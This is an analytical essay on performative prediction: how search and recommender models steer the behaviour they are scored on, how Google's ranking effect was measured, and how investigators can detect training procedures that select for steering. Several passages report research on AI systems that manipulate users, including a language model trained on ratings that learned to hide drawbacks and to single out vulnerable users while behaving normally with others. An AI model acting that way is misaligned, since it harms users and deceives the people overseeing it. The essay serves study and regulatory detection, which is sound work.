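In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favoring its own price-comparison service. Google's changes to its search engine had moved rival comparison sites down the results, often by several places, and displayed its own service in prominent boxes. The EU's General Court dismissed Google's challenge in 2021, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2024. A central technical question in the case was how much traffic the changes diverted.

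To imitate both parts of the change, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues looked at Google searches that would normally show a shopping box. The extension could only hide or reorder what was there, so they used pages without boxes as the starting point and treated the normal page as the one with boxes added. The first ordinary result then lost the following shares of its clicks:

| Change to the page | Share of the first result's clicks lost |
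|---|---|
| Add the shopping box | 23% |
| Add the box and advertisements | 44% |
| Add the box and move the result down one place | 53% |
| Add the box and advertisements and move the result down one place | 66% |

Adding the box and advertisements leaves the result with 56% of its clicks. Moving it down then removes about 39% of those, leaving 34% of the original number.

The 66% comes from the 3.2% of recorded events that involved a page with a shopping box. These are about 1,500 clicks, or roughly 200 for each of the seven arrangements if they were equally common. The reported loss of 25 points implies a fall from about 38% to about 13%. If each rate is based on 200 independent clicks, a 95% interval for the share lost would run from about 50% to 77%.

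Mendler-Dünner and colleagues then estimate how much of a rival site's traffic Google could redirect:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.30.

They present this as a thought experiment, and only the last of the four numbers comes from their data.

| Number | Meaning | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Share of the rival's referrals that come from Google | Assumed, with a reported figure of up to 82% for comparison |
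| 0.7 | Share of those referrals that arrive while the rival is in the top two results | Assumed |
| 0.8 | Reduction to allow for a weaker effect in second place | Assumed |
| 0.66 | Share of clicks lost in first place | Measured on searches with a shopping box |

The first assumption has some support, though the paper attributes the 82% to the Commission's decision and dates it to 2022, five years after the decision, so one of the two dates must be wrong. The experiment gives some support to the third assumption. Moving down one place reduced clicks by 39% for the second result and 44% for the first, so the effect in second place was about 11% weaker, and an allowance of 20% looks cautious. But this comparison covers only demotion, without boxes or advertisements. The experiment provides no evidence about the 0.7, because the extension did not record which websites people visited.

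The choice of 0.66 is harder to defend because it includes the effect of adding advertisements, while the case was about demotion and the shopping box. Using 0.53, the figure for those two changes, lowers the answer from 30% to 24%. But the experiment moved results down only one place in this comparison, and Google often moved its rivals down further, so the real loss could have been larger.

The calculation also assumes that a lost click is a lost visit. Somebody who doesn't see a comparison site near the top might type in its address instead. If a fifth of the lost clicks were replaced this way, the 30% would become 24%. And if the 0.8 leaves out people who go straight to the site, the result is a share of referrals rather than of all traffic.

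### Who took part, and for how long

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited people they trusted, either personally or by email. These participants may use search engines differently from other people. For example, someone who knows a lot about computers might look further down the page, which would make position matter less. The researchers collected only age group and language, so they could adjust for little else. They note that the Commission's decision reported an effect of similar size in the UK for a move of two places, which is some evidence that the result holds for other people.

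*Market or Markets?* (2024), a study of Americans' use of search engines, used a broader sample. The polling company YouGov approached 2,000 people, and 926 of them completed a survey and installed a browser extension. The researchers weighted the results to match the US adult population. Even then, people who installed the extension were slightly more likely to trust Google highly and use it every day. Weighting by age or sex might not remove this difference.

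The 85 participants made 45,625 clicks, an average of 537 each. Repeated clicks from one person are less of a problem here than in a trial that gives each person a single treatment. Each participant saw many arrangements, so a habit of clicking the first result with some appeal affects both the control searches and the altered ones. The remaining problem is that position may matter more to some people than to others.

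By a rough calculation, the 19-point effect would have a standard error of about 0.8 points if the seven arrangements had equal shares of the Google clicks and every click were independent. If the true effect also varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, having only 85 people adds a second source of error of about 1.1 points. Together, the two give a 95% interval of about 16 to 22 points. The interval would be wider if a few people did most of the searching. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling the data 200 times, but they don't specify whether they resampled clicks or people. Resampling clicks would leave out the second source of error. Either way, the effect is far too large to be due to chance.

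Each change in the five-month experiment lasted for only one search, so the experiment measured how people respond to an occasional swap on a search engine they otherwise have reason to trust. If Google put worse results first every time, people might learn to look further down, and the effect of position would shrink. A demoted shopping site might also lose more over the years than in a single search, as people forgot it existed. The experiment can't show which of these would happen, so its lower bound applies to the short run.

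*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, which tested whether different ranking algorithms for social media feeds could reduce political polarization without reducing engagement. Each participant stayed in one condition throughout. The researchers' browser extension intercepted posts from Facebook, X and Reddit on their way to the user's browser and sent the text of the first 50 to 100 to a server that ran the new algorithms. The extension could also add posts, which Powermeter could not do. The researchers assigned a seventh of the participants to each new algorithm and left two sevenths with their usual feed.

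This design allows habits and opinions to build up, but it needs many more participants because it compares different people, and those participants have to keep the extension installed. Of the 17,095 people who installed it between July and September 2024, 9,386 still had it after a week and 5,294 the following January. If one of the algorithms had annoyed people into leaving, those who stayed would no longer be comparable with the control group. Powermeter largely avoids this problem because a participant who leaves drops out of all the arrangements at once.

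Stray and colleagues' study is much larger than Powermeter and uses a similar tool, but it does not estimate Google's power over clicks. Such tools appeal to regulators because they need no cooperation from the platform. Carovano, one of Powermeter's three authors, works at the Italian Competition Authority, though the paper does not represent the authority's views. Powermeter leaves open how a measurement of performative power would fit into existing competition law.

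### Why clicks can confirm almost any ranking

Powermeter measured how clicks respond to position. It did not measure how well Google predicts clicks, because the researchers had no access to Google's predictions. Without those predictions, we can't calculate a loss to split, and the lower bound of 0.27 doesn't limit the steering gain.

In every arrangement the experiment tested, the first result got the most clicks on average. This finding shows why the split is needed. If a search engine's ranking were tested by whether people click most often on the top result, Google's original order would pass, but so would all three altered orders. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all these rankings are close to performatively stable, at least among rankings that make the same swap for everybody. Retraining on the clicks from a swapped page would tend to keep the new first result at the top,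 because it got the most clicks there.

An example with two pages, A and B, shows what this does to a measured loss. When A is first, 43% of people click on A and 15% on B. When B is first, 24% click on A and 35% on B. The figures for A come from the experiment, the 15% is roughly what its results imply for the second result, and the 35% is made up for the example. One model ranks A first and forecasts 43% and 15%. The other ranks B first and forecasts 24% and 35%. Each model's average Brier score over the two pages is:

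| | Clicks with A first | Clicks with B first |
|---|---|---|
| Model that ranks A first | 0.186 | 0.243 |
| Model that ranks B first | 0.224 | 0.205 |

Each model predicts better than the other on the clicks that its own ranking produced. A company that had deployed the second model would see perfectly calibrated forecasts, and the first model would look worse on the same clicks. But moving from the first model to the second has a learning gain of −0.038, because the second model predicts existing behavior worse. The steering gain of 0.019 offsets about half of that loss, because people start clicking on what the second model ranks at the top.

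A fairer test of the ranking compares the pages in the same position. In first place, A gets 43% of the clicks and B gets 35%. In second place, A gets 24% and B gets 15%. People prefer A in both positions, which we could not tell from the clicks under either ranking alone. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues made the first-place comparison with real data. Google's first result got more clicks at the top than the second or third result did when the extension put them there, so Google's order seems to reflect what people find relevant, as well as influencing what they click on.

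Outside researchers with data like Powermeter's could also fit one model to clicks from the original pages and another to clicks from swapped pages, then score both models on fresh clicks from each arrangement. This would fill in all four cells of the table and give a learning gain and a steering gain for the researchers' own models. To do the same for Google's models, they would need the click probabilities Google forecast for each result before anybody clicked.

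## Whether training sought the steering gain

A video service's model can produce a steering gain even if nothing in its training rewarded it for changing what people watch. Suppose the service trains the model on old viewing records and then launches it. If viewers follow the new recommendations, their behavior moves toward the forecasts and the loss falls. Another service might try dozens of models on live viewers and keep the one with the lowest loss. That procedure rewards steering, even if nobody at the service has thought about it. Both services could measure the same steering gain, so its size doesn't show whether training selected for it.

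Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe the difference as one between revealed and hidden incentives. An incentive to steer exists if steering would improve the score. A training procedure reveals the incentive if a learner with enough capacity and training would come to act on it more often than chance, and hides it otherwise. Even a revealed incentive may have no effect, for example because the pattern is too hard to learn.

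### The two terms of the gradient

Training usually changes a model's parameters in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. The gradient, meaning the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, gives that direction. Because θ appears twice in the performative risk, its gradient has two terms:

∇Risk(θ, D(θ)) = ∇₁Risk(θ, D(θ)) + ∇₂Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The learning term, ∇₁, measures how the loss changes when the model changes and the data stay fixed, while the steering term, ∇₂, measures how it changes when the data change and the model stays fixed. For a very small update, the two terms give the learning gain and the steering gain with their signs reversed, because a gain is a fall in loss.

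*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) uses this split to explain why retraining can miss the performative optimum, and to design a method that finds it under certain assumptions. Data from the current deployment are enough to estimate the learning term, but estimating the steering term also requires information about how the data change with the model.

| Procedure | Data it uses | Terms it follows |
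|---|---|---|
| Training once on past data | Records from before the launch | Learning, on the old data |
| Repeated retraining | Records from the latest deployment | Learning, on the latest data |
| Performative gradient descent | Records from several deployments, compared with one another | Learning and steering |
| Trial and error after launch | Each variant's loss on the data it produces | The sum of the two |
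| Choosing the winner of an A/B test | Each candidate's loss in its own arm | The sum of the two, among the available candidates |

Izzo and colleagues' performative gradient descent begins with ordinary retraining, then estimates the population's response by comparing recent deployments. It needs at least as many deployments as the model has parameters. Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems*, instead deploy two slight variations of the model for each parameter, so one step for a model with ten parameters takes 21 deployments. The trial-and-error methods that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey don't need to separate the terms. They vary the model slightly, measure how the loss after deployment changes, and move the model in the direction that lowers it.

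Following the steering term need not mean manipulating anyone. Suppose a seller adds a profit margin of θ dollars to a product and sells 100 − 10θ units a day, and the loss is the negative of daily profit. A procedure that follows only the learning term treats today's sales as fixed, so it keeps raising the margin until, at $10, nobody buys. A procedure that follows both terms stops at $5, for a profit of $250 a day. Izzo and colleagues show that in problems of this form, retraining in small steps settles at exactly twice the best value. Compared with charging no margin, the $10 margin has a learning gain of 1,000 and a steering gain of −1,000, while the $5 margin has gains of 500 and −250, so the procedure that follows both terms changes customers' behavior less.

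### The gains in the coin example

In the coin example of Perdomo and colleagues, keen viewers get a forecast of ½ + θ and watch with probability ½ + μ + εθ. For everyone else, the plus signs become minus signs. This time μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.25, and the baseline is θ = 0, a forecast of 50% for everyone. Working out the risks gives

learning gain = 2μθ − θ²,

steering gain = 2εθ².

| Procedure | θ | Forecast for keen viewers | Share who then watch | Learning gain | Steering gain |
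|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training once on baseline data | 0.1 | 60% | 62.5% | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |
| Repeated retraining, to the stable model | 0.133 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.0089 | 0.0089 |
| Direct optimization, to the performative optimum | 0.2 | 70% | 65% | 0 | 0.0200 |

The first model learned only from data that no forecast had influenced, yet a third of its total gain comes from steering. Retraining raises the steering gain further, although no step searches for it. Each round fits viewing data that earlier forecasts have already shifted, which makes the next forecasts more extreme. Only the third procedure searches for steering gain, and its model's entire gain comes from steering. On the baseline data, that model predicts no better than a forecast of 50% for everyone.

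The gradient's two terms show where each procedure stops. The learning term, 1.5θ − 0.2, is zero at the stable model, so retraining stops there. The steering term, −0.5θ, is about −0.067 at that point, so slightly more extreme forecasts would still lower the loss. Past the stable model, the learning term is positive because the forecasts are exaggerated. At the optimum, the learning term of +0.1 cancels the steering term of −0.1.

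The learning gain of exactly zero depends on ε being 0.25. In general, steering makes up 2ε/(1 + 2ε) of the total gain for the model trained once, 2ε for the stable model and 2ε/(1 − 2ε) for the optimum. With ε at 0.1, the shares are 17%, 20% and 25%. These shares are so close that an analyst could hardly use them to tell the procedures apart.

If people react against forecasts, the steering gain is negative for all three models, though direct optimization limits the damage. With ε at −0.25, the steering gains are −0.0050, −0.0032 and −0.0022. The optimum forecasts 56.7% for keen viewers, but 58.3% of them will watch. So a procedure that takes steering into account may produce forecasts that are either too moderate or too extreme.

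### Selection by A/B test

A service can also reach the optimum without estimating anyone's response. Suppose it trains three models on the baseline data with different settings, gets θ = 0.1, 0.133 and 0.2, and then tests the models on live viewers.

| θ | Loss on baseline data | Loss in the model's own arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2400 | 0.2350 |
| 0.133 | 0.2411 | 0.2322 |
| 0.2 | 0.2500 | 0.2300 |

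The live test reverses the ranking. With 10,000 viewers in each arm, the difference between the first and last models has a standard error of about 0.002, so the exaggerated model would nearly always win a test between those two. All three models learned from frozen data, and only the choice among them selected for steering. Hardt and colleagues accordingly group A/B testing with ex-post optimization.

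The range of candidates limits how much steering one test can select. If every candidate has θ between 0.09 and 0.11, the winner's steering gain can be only about 0.001 larger than that of the model with θ = 0.1. But a service that runs such a test every month, with new candidates close to the latest winner, will gradually move toward θ = 0.2. It could avoid this by choosing the model with the lowest loss in the old arm, where the candidates' forecasts are only shadow scores. That rule would pick θ = 0.1, which still has a steering gain of 0.005.

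### Tests for exploiting a self-caused shift

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues built small tests to find out which training procedures reveal an incentive to steer. In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both is best in any one round. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero in the next round, and so predictable. Each such prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected loss, so this strategy can reduce loss in the long run only if the first number's variance is larger than 0.25. A learner fails the test if it adopts the strategy.

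The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to the current reward and takes a full point off the next one. The researchers set the learner to maximize only the current reward, so it should defect. It fails the test if it cooperates, because it is then giving up current reward to improve the situation it will face later.

Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. With the same loss function, they often failed under population-based training, which runs several learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made failure more common. Each learner has its own copy of the environment, so a learner that makes its environment easier scores better and gets copied. An A/B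 test selects models in much the same way when it scores each model on the people that model has influenced.

Giving future rewards no weight was not a reliable safeguard. Some learners failed even when replacement happened after every round, which leaves no time for a long-term benefit to show up in the score. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the procedure picks up a correlation between cooperating and being in a better situation: a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so cooperators tend to be in better situations. To check this, they ran Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, with no population and no weight on the future. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

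Their remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through one another's environments so that none benefits from its own influence. Failures fell to nearly the level of ordinary learners, though with ten learners and replacement after every round, cooperation still reached 20%. The remedy did not work well in a larger simulation of news recommendation, where population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. The researchers had built the shift into all of these environments, so the results show what a procedure can select for, but not how often real services do so.

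### Later work on incentives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use a causal diagram to check for an incentive to control something. The incentive exists if a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the score. When a service scores a model after launch, the chain runs from the forecast, through people's behavior, to the loss.

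To remove the incentive, Farquhar and colleagues score each decision as if the protected part of the world had developed as it would have under a default decision. For a forecaster whose default is the old model φ, this means minimizing Risk(θ, D(φ)), which rewards only the learning gain. In the coin example, the result is θ = 0.1, which still produces a steering gain of 0.005, though training did not seek it. Farquhar and colleagues warn of such side effects and say their method is safe only where unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They add that experiments can't identify the necessary effects beyond a single time step, so the method also needs a trustworthy model of the environment.

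In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared a simulated recommender that maximized long-run engagement with one that maximized only immediate engagement. Both moved users' preferences toward the same point, but the short-sighted one did so less strongly. One baseline was the preferences users would develop if they saw random recommendations. On the study's measure of unwanted shifts, the long-run recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a recommender penalized for shifting preferences. Rewarding future engagement therefore increased the shift, but much of it occurred without that reward.

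Selection for influence can also happen when the score is a rating instead of a prediction error. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a small language model trained repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, and those who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. In another setting, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, and the model learned to recognize them and behave normally with everyone else. Harmful behavior and ratings both rose between the start and end of training, which is good evidence of selection. Williams and colleagues concede that the first setting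 is unrealistic, and the study doesn't show how often real users give such ratings.

*MONA* (2025) removes this kind of feedback by training an agent only on the reward for its next action. That reward includes approval based on the action's expected long-term value, so the agent can learn to act with foresight, but training never rewards it for the later effects of its actions.

### Separate models for steering and scoring

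In all the procedures so far, people respond to the same model that the firm scores. A firm could instead publish one model and privately score another, as in the paper by Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues first titled *The Decoupled Risk Landscape in Performative Prediction*. Changing the private model then doesn't affect the data, so the gradient for that model has only the learning term. Changing the published model affects the loss only through people's responses, so its gradient has only the steering term.

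In the coin example, as before, the best pair publishes forecasts of 100% and 0%. (The paper's solution sets the published θ to 1, which would mean a forecast of 150% for keen viewers.) With the current numbers, viewing moves to 72.5% and 27.5%, which are also the private forecasts. The loss is 0.1994, compared with 0.2300 for the best single model. Measured from the flat 50% forecast, the private model has a learning gain of about −0.006 and a steering gain of about 0.056.

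Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues prove that, for losses with enough curvature, a pair of models beats the best single model whenever the performative optimum is not stable. They also give a minimum improvement, which is 0.0025 here. The service could gain that much by still publishing 70% for keen viewers while privately forecasting 65%, the share who will actually watch. The best pair gains another 0.028 by publishing far more extreme forecasts.

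The paper gives an algorithm that adjusts both models at once and proves that it finds the best pair under certain conditions, including a convex loss. In a simulation of an airline selling 100 products, the company advertised one set of prices on comparison sites and charged another, and earned more than with the best single set. On real credit records with simulated responses, a bank predicted defaults more accurately with two models than with one. Such a firm might limit the gap between its two models for fear of losing customers, so the researchers added a penalty for that gap. Weak penalties left the gap large, and strong ones removed much of the firm's advantage. The researchers conclude that firms have little reason to restrain themselves and that regulators should intervene.

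Capping the gap between the two models' forecasts could effectively limit the advantage of having two models. The paper proves that if the forecasts differ by at most c′ on average, this advantage is at most c′ times the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the forecast. That rate is 2 for the Brier score, so a cap of 5 percentage points guarantees only that the advantage is at most 0.10. In the coin example, though, the same cap would reduce the advantage from 0.031 to about 0.005.

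A firm can have innocent reasons for publishing a model that differs from its private one, such as wanting the published model to be easy to understand. Those reasons don't explain why it would adjust the published model whenever the private model's loss changes, and that feedback contains only the steering term.

### Evidence of selection

An investigator can start with the training objective and the code. A program takes steering into account if it estimates how the data respond to the model and uses that estimate to lower the loss. Cyffers and colleagues label the two parts of the gradient "non performative" and "performative" in their algorithm. But an ordinary objective doesn't rule out selection for steering, as the tests with population-based training showed. Clean training records don't rule out steering either, since a platform can train its model entirely on frozen data, make its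 predictions, and then push people toward the predicted outcomes.

A model trained only on data from people not exposed to predictions can't have learned how people respond to predictions. If its training data come from its own deployments, the investigator needs to know whether the training procedure fits each batch separately, as retraining does, or compares losses across deployments.

The rule a firm uses to choose among finished models matters just as much, though the firm may not think of it as training. An investigator should ask for the rejected candidates as well as the chosen model, then score them all on data from the old deployment. If the firm repeatedly chose models that did worse on those data but better in their own arms, its choices favored steering, though a single such choice could be luck. If the firm's performative power is close to zero, the 4LP bound implies that it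 had little to gain from such choices.

The most direct test is to train a comparison model on frozen data, with the same features, design and amount of training, and measure both models' steering gains in a randomized experiment. In the coin example, the comparison model would have a steering gain of 0.005. If the firm's model has a gain of 0.0089, retraining alone could explain the difference. Retraining to the stable model can't explain a gain of 0.020, so some other part of the procedure must have pushed the forecasts further.

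If the population also drifts for other reasons, as in the framework of Lee and Zrnic, a comparison model trained in January will be out of date by June. Suppose μ rises from 0.1 to 0.12 over those months. Retraining takes the firm's model to θ = 0.16, with a steering gain of 0.0128, while the January model's gain is still 0.0050. A comparison model trained on June data from people without predictions would have a gain of 0.0072, so drift accounts for 0.0022 of the 0.0078 difference between the firm's model and the January model. The comparison data should therefore be free of the model's influence but as recent as the firm's own data.

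Forecasts that stay more extreme than the outcomes are another clue to direct optimization, since retraining on enough data would correct the exaggeration. But overfitting, in which a model mistakes chance patterns in its training data for real ones, can also make forecasts too extreme. To distinguish the two causes, the investigator can compare groups that respond to forecasts with groups that don't. If the firm fits each group separately, direct optimization exaggerates forecasts only for the groups that respond, while overfitting would exaggerate them for both. In the coin example, direct optimization adds 5 points for keen viewers when ε is 0.25 and nothing when ε is zero.

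A small steering gain doesn't rule out that the training procedure selects for steering, because the model may be too weak to exploit what the procedure rewards. In Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. A firm that installs a stronger model should therefore repeat the comparison, even if its training procedure is the same.
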